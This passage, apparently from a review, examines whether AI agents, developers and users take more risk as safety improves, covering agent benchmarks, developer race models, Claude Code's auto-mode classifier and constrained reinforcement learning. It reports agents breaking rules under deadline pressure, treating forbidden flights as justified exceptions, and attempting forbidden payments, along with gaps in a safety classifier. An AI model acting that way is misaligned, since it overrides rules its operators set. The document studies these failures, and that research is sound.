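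The fall in Qwen's adherence is harder to dismiss. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasting model with two others, Qwen's adherence fell by 4.8 and 5.9 points. Forecasts could have this effect by acting as a protection, so that the agent checks less because another model is checking. The forecasts could also be wrong. In separate tests, forecasting models with good overall accuracy often missed risky actions, especially several steps ahead. An agent that relies on a forecast that misses a risky action is like a robot that underestimates a hazard, in that it takes more risk by mistake and not because it is trading a safety gain for reward.

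To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them. The table shows Qwen's results in the enforced version.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation, same risk judgement | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

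The reversed forecasts gave the highest adherence, probably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Accurate feedback on the next action was no better than the normal forecast, so errors in predicting immediate consequences do not seem to be the main obstacle in the enforced version. But Qwen's fall occurred in the optional version, where nothing blocked its actions. Zhao and colleagues did not alter the forecasts there, so their tests can't show whether a sense of safety or bad forecasts caused the fall.

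The agents' written reasoning offers some support for felt safety as an explanation. In one task, an agent had drafted a compliance report and, because filing the report would be irreversible, asked for a forecast first. The forecast showed zero risk, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. In another task, an agent published a statement after a zero-risk forecast without checking again, but its earlier checks supported publication and the evaluator found no violation. Both agents treated the forecast as reassurance, but they had prepared these actions beforehand and might have taken them anyway.

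### Trust and warnings

A prompt can also signal how much freedom an agent has. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 simulated work tasks, each with two versions of the prompt. One version told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within its normal role. The other strictly prohibited actions outside that role and told the agent to watch for safety risks. A simulated user then pressed the agent to go further than it should.

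Across both versions, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. The warning lowered the rate for most models and most kinds of risk. It made little difference to the two Claude models, whose rates were already below 10%, and helped less when the danger came from misleading information or from errors that built up over many steps.

This resembles people taking more care when they feel less safe, but without a neutral prompt for comparison, it is unclear whether the warning made agents more careful or the expression of trust made them less so. The warning also restates a rule, which an agent could follow without changing its estimate of the task's danger. Trust does not make a mistake less harmful, so it is not a form of protection.

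Jia and colleagues also found that models with lower rates of unsafe behaviour generally completed more of their tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between unsafe behaviour and task completion. Some models are better at finding a safe way to do the job, so the differences between models don't look like different choices along a single trade-off between reward and safety.

### A claim of risk homeostasis

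Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, makes the most direct claim that language-model agents compensate for safety. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares the results to Wilde's theory that people steer towards a target level of risk. The first of four studies consisted of 150 simulated group conversations. In each, ten agents running on one model lived together under an authority figure who became increasingly coercive. The number of agents instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect others varied from none to all ten.

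In English, a "collective pathology" index fell from 1.27 with no instructed agents to −1.22 with all ten instructed. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire" and suggests that instructed agents talked about group harmony, took this talk as a sign that the group was safe, and let the coercion continue.

The index does not measure risk-taking. It combines three keyword counts:

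index = private monologue + sexual content − protective language

Fukui standardised each count before combining them. None of the three counts measures whether an agent accepted more danger in return for something it wanted. The index could also rise when an agent names a sexual demand while refusing it, or privately worries about what is happening.

The refusal rates fit poorly with a backfire. When the authority figure ordered the group to keep silent, Japanese-speaking agents refused 52% of the time when no agents had the instruction and 74% when all of them did. Fukui replies that these refusals were vague appeals to the group and did not confront anyone. That may be a weakness in how the model protects others in Japanese, but it is different from taking more risk because of protection.

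The statistical evidence is also weaker for the Japanese effect than for the English one. Fukui did not preregister the first study, and the reversal was not one of its hypotheses. In a later study of three model families, the instruction improved results in English for all of them, but whether it backfired in Japanese depended on the model. Wilde's theory would also not easily explain why the same instruction helped so much in English. Nobody measured how much danger the agents perceived or whether they had a target level of danger.

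### Deadlines, targets and high stakes

The evidence that pressure for results weakens safety is stronger. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents rules that conflicted with their goals. For example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The tasks covered travel planning, websites, software tools and a medical scenario.

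| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to achieve more, but only GPT-4o and, by a small margin, Llama-3-70B achieved more of their goals. Gemini broke many more rules and also achieved fewer of its goals, so pressure may have made it worse at the task overall.

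GPT-4o's results resemble those of a fixed-penalty agent whose rewards have risen. Jiang and Tang imposed the rules as strict limits, yet the model's behaviour suggests that enough pressure could outweigh them. But the experiment changed more than the reward, because in some tasks no plan could satisfy both the goal and the rules. The agent then had to break a rule or refuse, and the scoring counted a well-explained refusal as a success. A clean test of reward would change only the value of the result and keep the available actions the same.

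Jiang and Tang describe one case that comes closer. An agent facing the same impossible journey refused and explained why when there were no signs of urgency, but treated the flight as a justified exception when there were. Hiding urgency and setbacks from the part of the agent that makes decisions reduced the drop in rule compliance from 22 to 13 percentage points for Gemini and from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o, so the effect depended heavily on the model.

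Reminders did not reliably help here. GPT-4o kept 51.1% of the rules under high pressure when its prompt repeated them, slightly fewer than without the reminder, while Qwen3-32B improved from 32.8% to 40.9%. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations also did not prevent the drop in compliance. The safety prompts that worked so well for Tang and colleagues mostly addressed carelessness, whereas these rules made it harder for the agent to reach its goal.

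Agents may also take more risk the longer they are pressed. When Jia and colleagues let the simulated user press five agents for up to ten turns instead of four, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43% to 49%. The rise was largest, from 63% to 80%, in tasks designed to let small errors build up, so part of it may reflect accumulated mistakes rather than a greater willingness to take risks.

Higher stakes can make agents either more or less reckless. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older models to make bank transfers, with a firm limit of $1,000 per payment. With ordinary requests, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of cases. When the request described a high-stakes emergency, the rate fell to 12%. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 0% to 18%.

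Llama's result contradicts the prediction that a fixed-penalty agent should take more risk when success becomes more valuable. Perhaps the emergency made the payment seem more important but also drew attention to what could go wrong. The wording may also have resembled fraud, which models often learn to distrust. A prompt that raises the stakes is therefore a poor substitute for a higher reward, because the experimenter cannot tell which part of the message the model responded to.

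### When an action can do no harm

Yu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite of risk compensation, which predicts that an agent will be bolder when its mistakes have no consequences. When Llama could only write text and could not move money, it never recommended breaking the payment rules. With a working payment tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of request.

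The two settings differ in more than danger. Refusing is a familiar response in conversation, while a payment tool gives the model a task to finish. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents may act unsafely because most of their safety training took place in conversations. If so, the models' caution depended on how closely the setting resembled their training rather than on the actual risk.

Risk compensation cannot explain another difference in the same experiment. In requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden payments in 82% of cases when software blocked them, but completed them in only 41% when nothing did. The agents received no notice of the block before they acted.

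## Do the people who deploy safer agents take more risk with them?

People set an agent's limits, choose its tasks and decide how much it may do without asking, so they can compensate for a safety gain even if the agent does not. For example, when the warehouse robot has a speed limit of 2, a softer bumper that halves the hazard from 2 to 1 reduces the cost from 8 to 4. If the owner then raises the speed limit to 3, the cost rises to 9, and robot and owner together have an offset share of 1.25.

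### One developer's choice

Trammell (2024) models the same decision for an AI company in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then picks C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. The system either causes a catastrophe, which counts as 0 for the developer, or turns out to be safe and is worth C + b. The constant b is the value of not deploying, measured from the catastrophe. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), so the developer maximises:

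exp(−C/S) × (C + b)

One more small unit of C raises the payoff from a safe system by a proportion 1/(C + b) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives:

C = S − b

survival = exp(b/S − 1)

If S is below b, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. The table shows the developer's choice of C and the resulting probability of survival. In the last column, C cannot go above 3.

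| Safety work S | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 1, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C = 1, 37% | C = 0, 100% | C = 0, 100% |
| 2 | C = 2, 37% | C = 1, 61% | C = 1, 61% |
| 4 | C = 4, 37% | C = 3, 47% | C = 3, 47% |
| 8 | C = 8, 37% | C = 7, 42% | C = 3, 69% |
| 16 | C = 16, 37% | C = 15, 39% | C = 3, 83% |

At b = 0, the developer considers a world without AI as bad as the catastrophe. Doubling S then doubles C, and the probability of survival stays the same. Trammell thinks b above 0 is more typical. In that case, doubling S doubles C + b, so C more than doubles and the probability of survival falls. For example, if S rises from 2 to 4 at b = 1 and the developer keeps C at 1, the probability of catastrophe drops from 39% to 22%. But the developer raises C to 3, which increases the probability to 53%, an offset share of about 1.8.

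The developer still gains, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. People who would suffer the catastrophe but receive little of the benefit have more reason to object.

Once C reaches its ceiling, safety work reduces risk again. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more deaths because they made flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since a passenger gains little from a more reckless pilot.

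### What the result depends on

Whether developers respond to safer agents by taking more risk depends most on how much faster they could go. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers show no "meaningful restraint", and that if they already go almost as fast as they can, more safety work can't tempt them to go faster. Trammell guessed in reply that this was mostly true at the time but could change as systems become more powerful and more dangerous. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down. If they do slow down, they will have more room to speed up in response to later safety gains.

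The model also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. Suppose b = 1 and new work raises S from 2 to 4, but only for systems with C up to 1. The developer gains nothing by raising C above 1, so C stays at 1 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 39% to 22%, with no offset. An outside rule that caps C at 1 would have the same effect. Trammell therefore suggests favouring work on the systems that developers would release anyway, other things being equal.

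The results depend more on the exact survival curve than Trammell's post suggests. He says they also hold if the probability of survival is S ÷ (C + S). But then a developer whose S exceeds b always gains from more capability, so without a ceiling on capability there is no best choice. With a ceiling of 3 and b = 1, the developer chooses the ceiling as soon as S passes 1. More safety work lowers survival only at that point, where deployment becomes worthwhile and survival drops abruptly to about 25%. Survival then rises to 40% at S = 2 and 57% at S = 4.

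A developer can also misjudge the risk. If it always believes S is twice its true value, it picks C = 2S − b. Catastrophe is then much more likely at every S, but more safety work still lowers survival when b is positive. Survival falls further when the developer overestimates how much the safety work raised S. Suppose S rises from 2 to 3 at b = 1, but the developer thinks it has risen to 4. Survival falls from 61% to 37%, whereas it would have fallen to 51% if the developer had judged the improvement correctly.

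Timing can also reduce the offset. If the developer has already fixed C, new safety work helps in full until the next decision. Trammell expects compensation to be usually partial in practice, because of such delays and because gains have limits. The post gives one possible real case, in which training on human feedback made models more reliable, and this may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Nobody has measured how much of the gain this offset.

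Conversely, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can increase how much a reasonable developer is willing to give up for safety.

### Competing developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore how this pressure changes the effect of a safety breakthrough. The breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets each company accept a riskier and more capable system to beat the others.

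According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, competition can erode the entire benefit of a safety improvement. Companies already at their performance ceiling are again the exception. They can't go further, so every safety improvement reduces risk. In the model, a safety improvement can also increase risk overall, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the improvement scales and how the winner emerges. The announcement calls this highly unlikely in practice, which is more optimistic than Trammell's model suggests for a developer far below its ceiling.

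*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft on races between states, adds hostility between the rivals. In its model, more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster. But it does mean that safety work starts to reduce that risk sooner, because hostile rivals are already willing to use dangerous versions of the technology and have less caution left to give up.

Whether safety progress encourages a race also depends on what kind of progress it is. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a speed g, with their own top speed set at 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, where the disaster rate is constant above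 the threshold, two conditions decide the outcome:

pacing can last if disaster rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

endless racing can last if disaster rate ≤ (1 − g)α

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 1.2, the firms can keep pace with the threshold at no risk, and endless racing is not an equilibrium. If safety work makes the danger zone milder by cutting the rate to 0.4, firms that respond only to the current state of the race can no longer sustain restraint. They can race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. If safety work instead enlarges the safe zone by speeding up the threshold to g = 0.85, the cutoffs fall to 0.15 and 0.3, and endless racing is not an equilibrium even at a rate of 0.4.

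*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 participants, playing in pairs, responded more to their opponent than to the size of their risk. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and raised their own risk of a setback. Players whose risk could reach 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those whose risk could reach only 60%. Players in general chose it more often after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

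This suggests that people may compensate little for a moderate change in hazard but take a lot of risk when a rival makes progress. The findings about rivals came from an exploratory analysis, though, and the players risked only their own winnings.

### Letting the agent act alone

The best data on real users come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

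Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching and intervening when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as accumulating trust, but adds that some users may just have taken a while to choose the settings they preferred. People who distrusted the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

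Anthropic's auto mode is a clear case of a developer adding a protection and then giving its agent more freedom. The company introduced the mode in March 2026. It uses a classifier, a separate automated check, to block dangerous actions and let the rest proceed. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing approval rule as "purposefully conservative". By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on most plans, and staff told Willison (2026) that almost everyone at the company already used it.

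The company's own test allows a rough estimate of how much of its safety gain the change lost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands and the classifier stopped 937. The classifier missed only 6 of the 143 that the testers stopped.

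| Who checks | Dangerous commands let through, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Tester only | 910 |
| Classifier only | 116 |
| Both | 110 |

Adding the classifier while people kept checking would have prevented 800 dangerous commands. With the classifier alone, the number is 794, so the offset share from dropping the human check is about 0.01. Auto mode users on business plans produced about 25% more code submissions. If dangerous commands grew in proportion, the share would be about 0.04. For compensation to be complete, there would have to be almost eight times as many dangerous commands.

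The testers may have been unusually careless because they had no code of their own at risk. But even if people caught half of all dangerous commands, including half of those the classifier missed, the share would be only about 0.12. The classifier's accuracy outside this test is a larger worry. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not monitor file edits.

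Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. These figures have the same weakness as police crash reports, because they leave out the sessions that nobody flagged. If auto mode tripled the number of flagged sessions, total harm would rise despite the lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

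For some users, auto mode is a tightening. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off altogether.

### Trust, fatigue and compensation

A user whose trust is justified, meaning that their estimate of the agent's error rate is right, can still compensate when the agent becomes safer. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions per 1,000 and a user who reviews everything catches half, so 5 get through. A new version attempts 4. If the user keeps reviewing, 2 get through. If the user correctly concludes that the agent has improved and stops reviewing, 4 get through, an offset share of 0.67. The user saves a lot of time, and harm is still lower than before.

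Now suppose the agent attempted 4 harmful actions all along, and the user gradually learned this and stopped reviewing. Harm doubles from 2 to 4, but there was no safety gain to offset. Anthropic's figures on experience can't distinguish these cases, because Anthropic was releasing better models while users were learning about the agent.

Fatigue is another possibility. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were still paying some attention. Most individual commands are presumably harmless, which would explain much of the gap. In the test with planted commands, however, people caught about 17% of them early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although nothing had become safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, but a long run of harmless requests could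 also have made the testers feel safe.

Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when they had confidence in the AI. Some had chosen to pay less attention, while other lapses went unnoticed until something failed. One participant became more careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced programmers also develop shortcuts. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

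A direct test of risk compensation would give the same people a more reliable AI and see whether they checked it less. Experiments on checking have mostly varied the help people get instead. They do show that people's sense of protection can increase more than their actual protection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that laid out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

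In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI that showed its verdict and confidence, but not on one that showed only search results and quoted evidence.

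## How can compensation be measured and limited in an agent?

An engineer can measure compensation in a trained agent by saving its network, changing one feature of its environment at a time and comparing the agent's behaviour. This isn't possible with human drivers, because nobody can copy a driver and give one copy better brakes. The engineer also doesn't have to guess how much harm the old behaviour would have caused, which was the main difficulty in traffic research.

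### A test with two copies

The test uses two copies of each trained agent. The frozen copy stops learning, while the retrained copy keeps training in the changed environment. The experimenter makes three changes separately.

| Change | What to learn from the frozen copy | What to learn from the retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| True hazard halves, sensor reading stays the same | How much harm the old behaviour causes in a safer world | Whether lower costs lead to more risk |
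| Sensor reading halves, true hazard stays the same | Whether the agent reacts to apparent safety | Whether measured costs correct the mistake |
| Every reward doubles | Nothing, unless the agent can see rewards in advance | Whether higher pay leads to more risk |

For a language-model agent, the sensor reading can be a sentence in the prompt. In a simulated office, the experimenter can tell the agent that a filter checks its actions when there is no filter, or not mention a filter that is working. A similar test on drivers, such as telling them that their brakes had improved when they hadn't, would put them in danger.

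A real upgrade usually changes the hazard and the reading together, so a fourth run should combine the first two changes. Suppose an agent's cost averages 25 per episode, and engineers then halve the hazard. Replaying the old behaviour gives a cost of 12.5, and the retrained agent's cost is 20:

offset share = 1 − (25 − 20) ÷ (25 − 12.5) = 0.6

The frozen copy can also compensate if it has learned to use its sensor. If its cost is 15, its offset share is 0.2 before any retraining.

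Replaying the old behaviour is simple for a softer bumper, because the experimenter can halve the recorded costs. Better brakes also change how the robot moves, so the same commands would take it to different places. The experimenter should instead run the frozen copy with its sensor reading held at the old value. When only the reading or the reward changes, the expected fall in harm is zero and the offset share is undefined, so the experimenter should report the change in cost.

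Training also depends on the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the random choices during learning, so two seeds can produce very different agents. If costs before and after the upgrade each have a standard deviation of 5 across seeds, the 95% interval around the share of 0.6 is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 with ten seeds and about 0.4 to 0.8 with forty.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, came close to testing a change in the true hazard. They varied the number of hazards in a navigation task and trained a new agent for each number, with the multiplier fixed at 0.06 and a single seed.

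| Hazards | Return | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 397.2 |

They did not replay old behaviour, but we can roughly estimate the offset share by assuming that the same behaviour causes harm in proportion to the number of hazards. The share is then about −0.1 when hazards fall from eight to four, and about 0.3 when they fall from four to one. Small shares fit the theory, because these agents earned about 27 in all three cases and had little to gain from more risk.

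However, going from four hazards to two gives a share of about 1.8. The agent with two hazards never learned the task, and a few of its episodes had very high costs. With one seed, a failed training run can look like extreme compensation.

### Checking what the result means

The agent in the worked example stopped at a cost of 20 after retraining. If its cost limit is 25, in theory it should have returned to 25. To find out why it didn't, the experimenter can train another copy in the safer world with no penalty. If that copy's cost is also 20, the limit no longer constrains the agent, which already takes all the risk that benefits it. If the copy's cost is 60, the limit still constrains the agent, so the retrained agent either hasn't finished learning or has left part of its allowed cost unused.

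The limit must also be loose enough for the agent to do its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six tasks, and in two of them the returns of all four methods fell to near zero. If an agent earns almost no return, we can't tell whether it would trade safety for reward. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits, including one where allowing slightly more cost raises the return a lot and one where it raises the return only a little. For the Goal task, they suggest 15 and 40.

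An experimenter should calculate a share only after both the cost and the multiplier have stopped changing. With a limit of 25 in the Goal task, the PPO-Lagrangian agents that Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps averaged a cost of 25.5 near the end of training. Those that Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million steps averaged 55 in new episodes after training. Differences in settings may explain some of the gap, but an experimenter who stopped early could easily mistake unfinished learning for compensation. Training a third copy for equally long in the unchanged world helps to separate the two.

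Experimenters should also measure harm itself, because the training cost is often only a warning signal. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, but an episode ends in a collision only at a shorter distance. After a brake upgrade, such a robot might spend as much time close to obstacles as before but hit fewer of them. Its offset share would then be 1 for the training cost and much lower for collisions. The experimenter should therefore count collisions, along with any harm that the cost leaves out.

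### Lowering the limit with the hazard

The simplest way to stop a budget agent from compensating is to lower its limit in proportion to the hazard. If engineers halve the hazard and also cut the limit from 25 to 12.5, the agent can afford exactly the same behaviour as before. Designers can also choose to allow part of the offset:

new limit = old limit × (1 − (1 − s) × c)

Here s is the offset share they will accept and c is the fraction by which the hazard falls. For s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the new limit is 20, as in the worked example.

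Lowering the limit when the hazard falls gives up the reward that faster work would have earned. When better brakes reduce the warehouse robot's hazard from 2 to 1 and its owner cuts the limit from 8 to 4, the robot stays at a speed of 2 and earns 20, when it could have earned 25.9. It still earns as much as it did before the upgrade, whereas it would earn less if the owner cut the limit without improving the brakes.

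If engineers overestimate how well the new brakes work, the error reduces the robot's reward but not its safety. If the hazard falls only to 1.6, for example, retraining with a limit of 4 slows the robot to 1.58 and lowers its reward to 16.5, but its harm still halves. The formula should be used only to lower the limit, because applying it after an oil spill would allow more harm just as conditions got worse.

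Changing an agent's cost limit normally requires retraining it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this with a single policy that accepts different cost limits after deployment. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* makes retraining faster by storing the agent's cost information in one matrix, which can be updated without changing the rest of the network. An agent that adapts faster to a new limit could also compensate sooner if nobody lowers the limit.

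### Limits on each step

An agent can stay within its budget for a whole episode and still take a single very dangerous action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits how much of the budget the agent can use at each step, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the agent's circumstances. A simple version divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the agent may use 0.1 per step. If it has used only 1 after 50 steps, the limit rises to 9/50, or 0.18.

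This rule prevents isolated disasters but can still permit compensation. Better equipment reduces the cost of each action and leaves more of the budget for later steps, so the rule allows actions it would previously have blocked. Even a frozen policy could take more risk if it had already been proposing those actions. To keep the whole safety gain, designers have to limit the behaviour itself, as the warehouse robot's speed limit does.

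*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) presents a method that tightens safety limits when predicted risk rises or the budget runs low. This helps when conditions get worse, if the predictions are accurate. If the limits also loosen when predicted risk falls, the agent can take more risk and lose the benefit of safer conditions.

A cost limit of zero avoids the problem for any protection that only makes harm milder, because halving a positive cost still leaves it above zero. But agents trained under such a limit often can't do much. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) require each training update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cut in cost, which leaves room to improve reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, and they report high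 safety with strong performance on Safety Gymnasium.

Setting the reward to zero after any violation is a different kind of strictness, and it can work badly. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to plan driving routes. The score ran from 0 to 1 and dropped to 0 after an at-fault collision or certain other violations.

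| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Score used directly as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Budgets allowing 1% violations | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Using the score as the reward made the model worse than before. Every plan with a violation earned zero, so training couldn't distinguish plans with one violation from plans with several. The zero reward also didn't block any actions, so the model could still commit violations.

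### Limits on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of episodes. If one episode in ten has a loss of 100 and the rest have none, the average loss is 10 but the CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

An agent under a limit on CVaR (the average harm in its worst episodes) still has an incentive to compensate. If a softer bumper halves the harm in every episode, it also halves the CVaR, so the agent can take more risk until its worst episodes are as bad as before. The limit only stops the agent from using the safety gain to risk rare disasters while its average harm stays acceptable.

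Ordinary budget agents need this kind of check. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on one of these tasks. Return fell towards zero as they tightened the constraints, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130.

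Results were better with simulated walking and running robots. An agent with a penalty based on the worst predicted costs kept its CVaR within the limit on every seed in three of four tasks. In a single-seed test, a simpler, ordinary budget agent also met the CVaR limit on two tasks when trained with average limits of 10 or 5.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether episodes can be both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common for the walking robots and rare in navigation, where the robot may have to cross hazardous areas. However, at least one method met the limit in each of the four walking and running tasks, and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

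Designers can instead limit the probability that cost exceeds a threshold. This is hard to estimate when violations are rare, since 1,000 episodes may contain only one or two. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that counting violations and estimating CVaR both become unreliable in this situation, and proposes a more stable estimate. It takes its name from Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the standard deviation:

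probability that cost is at least m + a ≤ σ² ÷ (σ² + a²)

If the average cost m is 10, the standard deviation σ is 5 and the threshold is 25, then a is 15 and the probability is at most 10%. The true probability may be much lower, so an agent under this limit may be more cautious than necessary.

The training method from Dong and colleagues gives the worst attempts much more weight rather than setting a limit. If nine of ten attempts succeed equally and one ends in catastrophe, the catastrophe gets about 99% of the weight instead of 10%. In their first set of office-style tasks, the three models trained this way caused harm in 57% to 82% of the episodes that contained a hazard, compared with 79% to 92% before training and about 99% after ordinary GRPO. They completed 94% to 99% of the hazard-free tasks. In the second set, harm fell to between 0% and 28%, mostly because the models checked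 before acting.

The method should also resist one form of compensation, in which the model takes more risk because accidents are milder. Like GRPO, it divides the rewards by their spread, so in the example the catastrophe keeps its 99% even if it becomes half as bad. But if accidents became rarer, fewer groups of attempts would contain one, and the model could learn to skip its checks.

### Normalising the reward

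The experiments with larger rewards showed that rescaling reward and cost to a common size can stop an agent from responding to the increase. In GRPO, the order of rescaling and combining matters. Girgis and colleagues tested both orders in a small grid world, where they allowed the agent to step on lava in 1% of cases and to run its battery low in another 1%. When they rescaled reward and cost separately before combining them, violations rose towards these limits as the multipliers adjusted. When they rescaled the weighted sum instead, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there.

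Separate rescaling makes the multipliers work as intended, but an agent that uses its full budget can also compensate. The agent with joint rescaling left its budget unused by accident, so designers can't rely on this in other tasks. Both versions discard the actual size of the rewards, so the agent can't take a justified risk when success is unusually valuable.

### Strict priority for safety

An agent can also rank safety strictly above reward, making harm as unlikely as possible and using reward only to choose between equally safe options. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. No single reward number can represent this preference, because a large enough reward would outweigh a small enough risk.

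If such an agent finds its best behaviour, it never loses any of a safety gain by changing how it behaves. It could always keep its old behaviour after an upgrade, so it switches only to behaviour that is at least as safe, and its offset share is zero or negative. Doubling the reward doesn't make it less safe either.

Giving safety strict priority can greatly reduce reward. The warehouse robot is harmless only at a speed of 0, so under strict priority it would never move. Designers can let the agent accept a small loss of safety, but a robot that accepts any harm up to 8 is a budget agent again and can compensate up to that limit.

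*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar compromise. Each round of training first reduces cost, then increases reward within a cost limit. The paper reports fewer violations and better performance than other methods that learn from stored data, but the reward stage still allows the agent to incur cost up to the limit. Training also keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so it probably couldn't exploit new brakes until someone collected data with them.

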